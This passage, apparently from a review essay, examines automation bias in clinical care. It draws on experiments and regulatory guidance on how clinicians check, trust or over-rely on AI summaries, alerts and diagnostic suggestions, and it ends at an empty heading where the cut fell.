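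The summaries made little measurable difference. On a standard workload questionnaire, where lower scores mean less effort, participants averaged 24.5 with the summaries and 27.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated their confidence in the finished plans at 4.38 out of 5 with summaries and 4.27 without, and found the two versions of the dashboard about equally usable. But 15 of the 16 said the summaries were valuable for coping with the amount of data or making sense of it, especially over long periods. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of a strict time limit could have hidden a saving in effort. With only 16 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

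How participants used the summaries is more informative than these averages. Many read the summary first and then checked particular charts to confirm it, instead of scanning all the charts. One was glad not to have to make "a summary in my head". Another expected to spend less time on the data and more with the patient, because "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it".

Checking a summary against the chart should catch some errors, such as a stated average of 123 when the line on the chart stays around 133. It is much less likely to reveal a week of high morning readings when the stated average is correct. A clinician without a summary might also have missed those readings, but she would have had to decide for herself what to look for.

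One participant went further and said they would consider skipping the manual review of the raw data if they had the chat feature the researchers also demonstrated. This was a remark about a prototype, and people don't always do what they say they would, but it suggests that clinicians could gradually stop using the chart beside a summary.

Participants rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average, and higher trust ratings went with higher confidence in the plan (a correlation of 0.46). Pakianathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people relied on the summaries more when they trusted them. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything and some patients were probably easier to plan for. Nobody scored the plans, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Trusting the summaries may have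 been reasonable, since a later check found their figures mostly close to the data. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have needed to include some incorrect summaries and record what participants did with them.

### A narrative dashboard in mental health care

Clinicians were more enthusiastic about a dashboard that puts text first. In *MIND*, Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) developed it with five mental health experts, using phone and wearable data, questionnaires, clinical notes and session transcripts. The first prototypes relied heavily on charts, which the experts found overwhelming and hard to interpret. One expert said that clinicians often have only about five minutes to review a patient before a session. The final version's main screen consisted of short statements, and clinicians could click to see the charts.

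The software uses statistical routines, rather than an LLM, to detect trends, outliers and changes since the last session. An LLM searches for other patterns with a tool that retrieves the actual values, then combines all the findings into statements of fewer than 15 words. A similar program might detect the regular swing between mornings and evenings in a week of blood pressure readings, because the routines include a test for cycles, but it would need the individual readings rather than daily averages.

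Zou and colleagues tested the dashboard with 16 other clinicians. Each had six minutes to review one simulated patient with MIND and six minutes to review another with a more conventional dashboard, and ended each review with a spoken summary. Afterwards they rated both on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | MIND | Conventional dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 |
| Supports clinical decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 |
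| Could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 |
| Information is trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. All 16 clinicians preferred MIND but reported no significant difference in workload, much as in the cardiac study.

These results are weaker evidence for text over charts than they seem. The conventional dashboard also contained text generated by the same software, next to its charts. The dashboard sorted the material into four tabs by source, whereas MIND combined the sources into a connected account. The study therefore mainly tested whether clinicians like having the sources combined for them, which they clearly do.

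It is less clear whether the clinicians understood the patients better. Zou and colleagues told participants that their reviews would not be graded, and did not report whether the spoken summaries included the most important facts. A high rating for "hidden insights" could mean that clinicians learned something they would otherwise have missed, or that a connected account feels more insightful than a set of tabs. Two of the experts had reviewed and approved the generated content in advance, so there were probably few errors to find. Participants already viewed AI favourably, with an average attitude score of about 8 out of 10.

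Zou and colleagues report that most participants checked the raw data before making a judgement, but two seemed to trust the AI too much. One of the two said, "I trust AI fully." Another participant, whose view may be more typical, was generally willing to trust the AI as long as the raw data were there to check. This is reasonable if the person sometimes checks, but a button that opens the data could also reassure people who never press it.

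### Chart-reading skill and who gains from a summary

How much a summary helps probably depends on how well the reader can interpret the charts without it. Reiter reports that experienced clinicians in the BabyTalk project and its predecessors were much better than junior ones at interpreting complex charts, perhaps because noise distracted the juniors more easily. In the 2008 experiment, senior staff also scored higher with graphs, averaging 0.36 to 0.38 compared with 0.29 to 0.31 for junior staff, although the overall differences between staff groups were not significant.

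The professionals in the cardiac study may have had little to gain from written summaries. They averaged 9.47 out of 12 on a short test of chart reading, and most regularly worked with patient-generated data. One said the summaries didn't make much difference to someone who could already interpret the charts, but would be very useful to a general practitioner. A study of general practitioners might find a larger benefit.

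People seem to prefer the format they are used to. Neonatal staff, who look at trend graphs every day, preferred graphs even though they did better with text. Several of the mental health experts wanted text, partly because charts were less familiar in their field. Neither preference is good evidence about which format helps people miss fewer problems.

If inexperienced chart readers do gain the most from seeing text and charts together, the clinicians who benefit most are also the least likely to notice errors in the text. A general practitioner who struggles to interpret a year of activity and blood pressure data, for example, may not see from the chart that the summary is wrong or leaves out something she needs to know.

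## The case that the cost of checking matters more than the prose

Even a clinician who could spot an error in a summary may not look for it, because looking takes time that she could spend on the patient. On the third view, the time needed to check matters more than how well the summary reads. People skip a check when it takes more effort than it seems to be worth, whether the output is a paragraph, a score or a pop-up alert. If so, rewriting summaries in plainer language will do little to help clinicians catch errors, but making the readings quicker to consult could help a lot.

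Suppose one summary in 50 contains a mistake that matters, and a proper check takes two minutes. Even if every check works, a clinician spends 100 minutes checking per mistake found. If a check takes ten seconds, she spends about eight minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a busy person might reasonably stop checking a fairly reliable system.

Her decision also depends on how often she thinks the summaries are wrong. If fluent prose makes mistakes seem rarer than they are, checking will seem less worthwhile, so fluency and the effort of checking could both matter. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, an article on how clinicians and AI interact, describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had changed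 a correct answer to an incorrect one. Overconfident people will also see too little reason to check.

### Verification complexity

Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review centres on verification complexity, roughly the mental work of checking an output against the information behind it. Checking a stated reading against one entry in a table takes almost no work. Checking a claim that a patient's blood pressure rose during a week of poor sleep takes more, because the clinician has to match two sets of data by date and decide whether they moved together.

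Lyell and Coiera looked at 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, although many researchers had thought it arose only when people did several at once. The single tasks where they found it typically involved diagnosis and were complex to verify. Only six of the studies came from health care, and few tested the bias statistically against a group working without automation. The link with complexity comes from comparing very different experiments, so something else about the harder tasks could explain it.

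The experiment with 120 medical students gives this view mixed support. Some cases required three prescriptions and others eight, with more patient details to cross-check, but Lyell and colleagues found that the longer cases did not increase automation bias errors. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the same experiment to examine how the students had checked. The prescribing software included a drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that alerts could be wrong and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

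Students who used the reference spent about 34% of their time in it when no software was checking their orders, 27% when the alerts were faulty and 18% when the alerts were correct. With faulty alerts, fewer of them opened the page on the dangerous medicine, and those who didn't open it were more likely to miss the error. We would expect this if people use software to save themselves the work of checking.

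But many students missed the dangerous prescription even after opening the page that would have revealed it: 46% did so with faulty alerts, compared with 35% when there was no software. So reaching the information is only part of the work of checking, and the reader also has to think about what it means for this patient. A button that opens the blood pressure readings makes them easier to reach but may do little to help the reader interpret them.

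### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Most experiments have found that people over-rely on AI systems no less when the systems explain their answers. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help, because a bad explanation would alert people to a bad answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI answers a question about a short passage, reading its explanation is hardly quicker than reading the passage.

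Five experiments with 731 participants tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how often people over-rely on it, meaning they accept its answer when it is wrong. Most of the experiments asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, people over-relied just as much when the AI explained its answer as when it gave only the answer. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. In a separate experiment, people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

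This is better evidence for the third view than the 2017 review, because Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied the effort required and the rewards. Its main limitation is that a maze solution is much easier to check than a patient summary. Tracing the suggested route to the exit shows that the answer is right, but a clinician can confirm that fourteen readings average 133 and still miss the high mornings. Easier checking helps clinicians catch omissions only if the check leads them to data that the summary didn't mention.

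The theory can also become too flexible, because we can explain any result afterward by saying that checking did or didn't seem worth the effort. To avoid this, researchers have to measure or change the effort of checking before they see the result, as in the maze experiments. Studies of clinical safeguards have rarely done so, and Lyell and colleagues noted in 2017 that attempts to encourage checking had shown little success so far.

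### Links from each sentence to its source

The most obvious safeguard is to link each statement to the data behind it. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, uses a generative AI tool to draft accounts of hospital stays. After a study there found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in those written by physicians, the system linked every fact in a draft to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

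Links save the reader from searching for the source, which could matter a great deal in a long record. But the article gives no figures on how often clinicians follow the links or whether doing so helps them catch more errors. NYU Langone planned a randomised trial that would turn the tool on for some clinicians and off for others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they took. This trial could show whether the tool is useful, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the links, because every clinician with the tool would also have the links.

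A statement about home readings can also draw on many sources, while a statement from clinical notes mostly draws on one. "The patient reported chest pain on Tuesday" has one source, but "home pressure averaged 133" has fourteen. If the link opened a table of all fourteen readings with morning and evening columns, the clinician would probably see the problem with the average immediately. A link that only confirmed the calculation would reassure her without showing the problem. Links also can't help with facts the summary leaves out, because there is no sentence to attach them to.

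### What physicians did with citations

The most detailed evidence on source links comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), a study of dermatology questions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, gives the relevant passages to an LLM, and shows the LLM's answer with the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

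For every question, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its citations, rated whether each cited passage had enough information to support that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Nobody told them which of CORA's answers were wrong.

Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. Some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The gain is still large, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would be pleased with it.

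Accuracy alone can't tell us whether physicians followed CORA when they should have. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures that count only the cases in which following or ignoring the system would change the result:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which she switched to CORA's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

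Someone who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. A perfect judge would score 100% on both. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were neither following CORA blindly nor ignoring it. But the results looked very different once Chanda and colleagues separated decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

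| What the physician did | Saw support | Saw no support | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Kept her own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease or drug but did not show that the answer was correct.

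These results don't establish that the citations caused all of this. The researchers did not randomly assign support, and physicians rated it only after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the citation generously, and those who were sure of their own answer may have read it strictly. Wrong answers with plausible citations may also have been harder to reject for other reasons. The groups are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%. Since nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, the study can't show whether adding them made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers.

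Trusting apparent support was also sensible most of the time, which is partly why the exceptions are dangerous. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw support, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

The study counts against the simplest version of the third view. These physicians could not skip the check, because the software made them rate every source before they could continue. It also highlighted the relevant sentences to save them reading. Checking was about as easy as a designer could make it, yet they still accepted many wrong answers that seemed to have support. But the model's fluent writing can't have been why they accepted them, because CORA only gave one of the multiple-choice options, with no explanation in polished prose.

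The evidence a reader checks against seems to matter, as well as the effort checking takes. CORA selected both the answer and the passages that appeared to support it, so reading those passages did not test the answer independently. A patient's full set of readings is a better test of a summary, as long as the software shows all of them and not just those that fit the sentence being checked.

### Charts beside the text

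Another way to make checking easier is to put the relevant chart next to each passage, so the reader doesn't have to look for it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues built an editor that does this for reports to patients with long-term conditions (*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, 2026). An LLM drafts short sections from medication lists, device readings and a brief dialogue, and the physician edits them on a single page with charts alongside.

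The editor also deals with some omissions. The instructions require the draft to state when data are missing, and a separate rule marks a case as urgent if the patient has missed an essential task, such as a daily blood pressure check. A patient who stopped measuring would therefore stand out even if the prose barely mentioned it. The rule would not help the patient whose morning readings were high, because that patient took every reading.

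Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and rated them on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant as good as their usual practice of writing reports by hand. The average across all questions was 4.86, and the physicians changed only about 8% of the content. The average for time and effort saved was 4.79, not significantly different from 5. One physician averaged 4.00 on this question and another 5.38, so with three people the overall figure means little.

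Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this result an "accountability paradox". Because physicians remain responsible for what they approve, they check the whole report however good the draft is, and so save no time. This would be reassuring about safety but discouraging about efficiency. It also fits the argument about the cost of checking, because a physician who could face a complaint or a lawsuit has more to gain from a check.

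The evidence for the paradox is thin, though. The paper reports physicians' ratings of the time saved but no measured review times. The researchers also planted no errors, so a light edit could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians missed errors. The physicians reported no safety-critical problems, but their own checking was in question. They were also approving documents to send to patients. A clinician who reads a summary for her own use before a visit doesn't have to sign it, and may feel less need to check every line.

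### Judging before seeing the AI's output

A clinic can ask clinicians to form a view before they see the software's output, instead of making the output easier to check. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested whether it matters when people see an AI's recommendation. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, participants, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Deference was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. The account doesn't give the size of this effect.

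In the same study, explanations from an LLM reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while others treat it as part of the evidence. Doctors may be less able to test explanations of home readings this way, because medical knowledge doesn't include what a particular patient's blood pressure was last Tuesday.

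Making a judgment before seeing an AI's answer doesn't always protect people from being misled by it. Every physician in the CORA study recorded an answer before seeing the system's, and many still abandoned correct ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe research on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they can rely on an AI, for example by having them wait for its explanation. These reduced over-reliance on wrong answers but also made people less willing to accept correct ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that adopts one should expect clinicians to complain.

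For home data, the main objection to checking the charts first is time. A clinician who studies a year of charts before opening the summary has already spent most of the time it was meant to save. A compromise might be to show her the charts for 20 seconds and ask whether anything needs attention. This would need testing, because she might answer "no" without thinking to get to the summary, or feel committed to a hasty first impression.

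### Marking uncertain passages

If a clinician can't check everything, the software could show her where a check is most likely to find an error. It might mark a sentence because the model's confidence in it is low or because the data behind it are poor. Software can count readings and report "only four readings this month," but a model's confidence in its own interpretation is harder to estimate and explain.

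Clinicians may not welcome either kind of marking if it makes the text harder to use. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) observed and interviewed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex cases with different kinds of AI support. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language. With a chatbot, they tended to scan its answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought, and then move on. They examined the reasoning more critically when it was laid out visually. The study was small and did not count the errors clinicians caught, but it suggests that a reader could easily skip over "possibly" in the middle of a paragraph.

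Marking also changes how people read the unmarked sentences. If a summary highlights two doubtful statements, a clinician with little time will probably check those two and accept the rest. This is a good use of her time if the marks are accurate. But the correct average of 133 would carry no mark, and marking other sentences might make it seem even safer. A test of this safeguard therefore also needs to measure how many errors and omissions readers catch in unmarked passages.

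### Why US device rules ask about independent review

How easily clinicians can check software's recommendations also affects whether US regulators oversee it. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that it be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The reasoning seems to be that a clinician who can examine the basis still makes the decision. If she can't, the software is in effect making it, and the regulator has more reason to examine the software.

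The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance describes automation bias much as researchers do, as a tendency that leads to both commission and omission errors. It adds that the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, so the FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion. The guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support for its account of automation bias, so it is better evidence of what the FDA believes than of how clinicians read summaries.

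Some of the FDA's advice is similar to the safeguards above. It recommends that software identify its inputs, explain its methods in plain language and point out missing or unexpected data. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most important information first. In one of its examples, software uses the daily step counts of patients with chronic lung disease to suggest options for follow-up. To allow independent review, the software shows the patient's average over time beside those of similar patients, and points out days with no data and large day-to-day swings.

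Software that is easy to check must still meet other criteria to be exempt. One excludes software that analyses a "pattern", meaning repeated measurements of a signal from the body. The FDA counts readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that interprets them is a device even if it shows its sources clearly. It is less clear whether twice-daily home blood pressure readings count, because the FDA treats a single result as ordinary medical information and acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements. The exemption also excludes software that makes recommendations to patients, as some consumer health apps do.

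At an FDA town hall in March 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said software using an LLM may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. When asked what kind of usability testing could demonstrate this, he said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might, in doubtful cases, request information about testing. A developer could therefore give clinicians everything they need for a review without measuring how many carry one out or how many errors those clinicians find.

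## What studies of alerts and decision aids found

Since the 1990s, researchers have counted the errors clinicians make when older kinds of software give them wrong information. In a typical experiment, clinicians work through cases whose answers the researchers know, sometimes with correct output, sometimes with wrong output and sometimes with none. Wrong output usually makes people do worse, by estimates ranging from a few percentage points to about 60. None of these experiments used summaries of home readings.

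### From flight simulators to clinics

In early experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people use a flight simulator with an automated aid that monitored the instruments but sometimes failed to announce a problem or recommended the wrong action. Goddard notes in a 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, that in two of Skitka's studies, people followed wrong recommendations (commission errors) more often than they missed unannounced problems (omission errors). A study by Mosier found the reverse, with omission errors in 55% of cases.

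Goddard and two colleagues also reviewed the research on automation bias across several fields. They retrieved 13,821 papers, of which 74 were relevant, according to their abstract as reproduced in the blog post *Automation bias* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2026). Only four experiments, all in health care, were similar enough to pool. Hillson and colleagues (1995), Tsai and colleagues (2003), and Southern and Arnsten, in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), had doctors read heart tracings with or without a computer's incorrect interpretation. Sowan and colleagues (2006) asked nurses to find errors in drug infusions, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

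| Study | Task | Wrong with computer output | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | Heart tracings | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai and colleagues | Heart tracings | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern and Arnsten | One heart tracing | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan and colleagues | Drug infusions | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |

Goddard's pooled estimate is that wrong computer output made a wrong decision 26% more likely in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). If we simply add the four studies together, people were wrong in 54% of decisions with the output and 42% without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

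The interval is probably too narrow because the decisions behind it are not all independent. Tsai's 360 decisions came from only 30 doctors, and a doctor who is swayed on one tracing is likely to be swayed on the next. Southern and Arnsten's 105 residents seem to have been counted twice, perhaps once for reading the tracing and once for recommending treatment.

Sowan's experiment also differs somewhat from the others because it tested whether nurses could check infusions more easily against computer-generated orders than handwritten ones, rather than how they responded to a computer's advice. The nurses preferred the computer-generated orders but did slightly worse with them. The difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that people can like a tidy format without checking any better.

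### Drug alerts and prescribing advice

Pop-up alerts help a great deal when they are correct. In the experiment with 120 medical students, correct alerts cut the share of dangerous prescriptions the students missed from about half to 8.3%. Each student worked through nine cases, three with each kind of support. Most of the planted errors could have caused serious harm.

False alarms had an even larger effect than missing alerts. Students left out a safe medicine that the patient needed in 7.4% of cases without software, but in 64.3% of cases when an alert wrongly warned against it. Lyell and colleagues had warned the students that alerts could be wrong. But users have to respond to an alert, and the students may have felt that leaving a medicine out was safer.

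The faulty software always combined a missing alert with a false one, so we can't tell how the students would have done if it had flagged nothing. The false alert might have made them suspicious of the software, or it might have made them think they had dealt with the only problem in the case. Similarly, a summary of home data that picks out a bad night's sleep could give a clinician the impression that the patient's blood pressure needs no attention.

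Goddard asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs) to choose a prescription for each of 20 written cases, then showed them simulated computer advice and let them change their answers. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases, but the GPs' overall accuracy still rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed 68 wrong prescriptions to right ones and 27 right ones to wrong ones. Very few of the GPs she approached took part, so the sample may not be typical.

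### Computer readings of heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and most ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis on it. This is perhaps the closest everyday precedent for a summary beside a chart, since the clinician sees a few computer-generated words next to the data they describe. She can still read the tracing before the suggested diagnosis.

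*The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* reports an experiment in which 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties read 100 tracings in three phases, one with no suggested diagnosis, one with a single suggestion and one with four. Half of the single suggestions were deliberately wrong. Accuracy improved with a correct single suggestion or with four suggestions, and fell with a wrong single suggestion. The four suggestions might have helped because the fellows still had to choose among them, but practice could also have contributed if the phase with four suggestions came last.

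Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 ECG readings by cardiology and other fellows. Thirty fellows reading 100 tracings three times would produce exactly that number, so this appears to be the same experiment rather than independent confirmation. Fellows from other specialties agreed with the computer more often than the cardiology fellows did. Wrong suggestions also made the fellows less confident. Some presumably sensed a conflict between the computer's suggestion and the tracing, but their accuracy still fell.

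Southern and Arnsten's study gives researchers a good reason to score what clinicians decide as well as what they notice when measuring the bias. Residents who saw a wrong computer interpretation read the tracing about as well as those who didn't, but 30% of them recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the tracing as showing poor blood flow, the figures were 54% and 25%. Researchers who had only asked what the tracing showed would have missed this difference. The residents saw one tracing, so the size of the effect could be specific to it.

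*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 real patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machines had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 patients. Doctors failed to correct it for 36 of them (40%), and 12 patients wrongly received blood thinners. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease care, cites another study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment.

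These figures are probably a better guide to everyday practice than the experiments, because the software made its own mistakes at its usual rate and the doctors were treating their own patients. But they don't show how much of the harm the software caused, because doctors also misread heart rhythms unaided and neither account includes doctors who read the same tracings without a computer diagnosis.

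### When the software marks nothing

For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If the software fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist can still find it, because she sees the whole image. Lyell and colleagues cite studies by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) as evidence that missing marks still lead to omission errors. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article, describes a study of this kind in which readers failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed. When a mammogram was ambiguous, they took the absence of marks as reassurance.

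Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But because it compared the same readers with and without AI, it is some of the best evidence that people overlook things when software doesn't flag them.

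Even a careful radiologist may miss cancers because her software didn't mark them. In an invented example, she looks at 1,000 ambiguous mammograms, of which 100 show cancer, and the software marks 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy cases. It leaves 740 mammograms unmarked, of which 20 show cancer. The chance of cancer in an unmarked mammogram is therefore 2.7%, down from 10%, so she is right to worry less about it. But she is the only safeguard for those 20 patients, and worrying less makes her less likely to find their cancers.

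AI can cause this sort of harm and still do good overall. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Results from older mammography software were less encouraging. In Goddard's review, four studies found that inaccurate software made readers worse both at finding cancers and at ruling them out. Another four found that software helped readers find more cancers but also increased false alarms. A few found no automation bias.

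### Wrong AI suggestions about images

The largest effects come from experiments in which AI suggests a conclusion about an image. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers. The radiologists had good reason to trust the supposed AI, because its suggestions had always been right on the ten mammograms they rated before the test.

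These falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the higher figures come from mammograms with correct suggestions, not from radiologists working alone. If the correct suggestions helped, an unaided radiologist would have scored somewhat below 80%, and the loss from a wrong suggestion would be smaller than 60 points. The choice of comparison made a large difference in the prescribing experiment, where the students' miss rate with faulty alerts was 69 points higher than with correct alerts but only 29 points higher than with no alerts.

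A recent experiment with written cases has the same limitation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation, and the other with an incorrect estimate and interpretation. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases with correct estimates and 45.3% with incorrect ones. For patients with cancer, the figures were 92.0% and 48.0%.

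Advanced residents' scores hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They also seemed to know when not to trust the AI. Their median confidence in its wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which gave an experienced reader a good chance of noticing. An average blood pressure of 123 instead of 133 is much harder to notice. The study had only ten residents at each level, and expert opinion, not biopsy results, determined the correct answers.

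Explaining an AI model's predictions may not do much to help clinicians when the model is biased. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased AI models. The clinicians' accuracy fell below its baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

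Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI model instead of invented advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the model's estimate. With AI, their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The AI made the experts' estimates better on average, but the results look less favourable where an estimate could affect a patient's care. Some DNA tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. The experts followed the AI across it 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. Some of the 38 may have been ordinary inconsistency, but this can't be checked because no group made the estimates twice without AI.

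### Why a rate of 7% can hide a large effect

Rosbach and colleagues divide those 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates made with AI and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. Goddard found rates between 6% and 11% in four earlier studies. In other experiments accuracy falls sharply, but much of the difference comes from what researchers divide by.

In Goddard's own experiment, the error rate depends on which decisions are counted. The GPs changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times. This is 5.2% of all 520 decisions, but in most of those the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. It is 17.3% of the 156 decisions in which the advice was wrong. In some of those, the GPs had already chosen the wrong medicine and had no right answer to lose. If they started out right about half the time, as they did overall, they gave up about 34% of their right answers when the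 advice was wrong. In the CORA study of dermatology questions, physicians gave up a similar share, 17 of 48.

The overall rate is the product of three things: how often the advice is wrong, how often the clinician is right beforehand, and how often she then gives up her answer. For the GPs, this is roughly 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34, or 5%. If the advice had been wrong in 2% of cases, and the GPs had been just as accurate beforehand and just as easy to mislead, the rate would have been about 0.3%, or one decision in 300.

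A low overall rate can therefore be good for patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians are good at catching errors. Several monitoring studies in Goddard's review found that people watch highly reliable systems less carefully, so as software improves and makes fewer errors, clinicians may miss a larger share of them.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians also ignore software when it is right. They override most of the alerts that interrupt their work, partly because of alert fatigue, which means they have seen so many unimportant alerts that they stop paying attention to alerts in general. In the student experiment, every dangerous prescription that got past a correct alert did so because a student overrode the alert. The students often explained that the patient needed the medicine for a particular condition or already took it regularly.

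However, many overrides are correct. Sánchez describes an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, so a clinician who dismissed every alert would usually have been right. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, so a clinician who waited for an alert would often have acted too late or not at all.

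A hospital therefore can't learn much from the override rate alone. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero could mean that clinicians accept everything without thinking, or that the software is accurate and the cases are simple. A high rate could come from fatigue or from good judgement about bad alerts. To tell these apart, someone has to review individual cases and decide whether each alert was right.

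Distrust can build up over a career. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about ECG software, most clinicians said they didn't trust the computer's diagnosis. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned early on to ignore it. One described the stress of seeing "STEMI", a serious type of heart attack, at the top of a tracing and finding no sign of it.

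Clinicians who say they distrust software may still follow it. Four of Goddard's GPs described the advice as unreliable, yet all four changed some answers after seeing it, and two of them changed right answers to wrong ones. The experiments on heart tracings also found that wrong suggestions influenced doctors, even though scepticism about these suggestions seems to be common. A clinician who says she never relies on the summary could still be relying on it for a few of her decisions.

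### Experience, trust and time pressure

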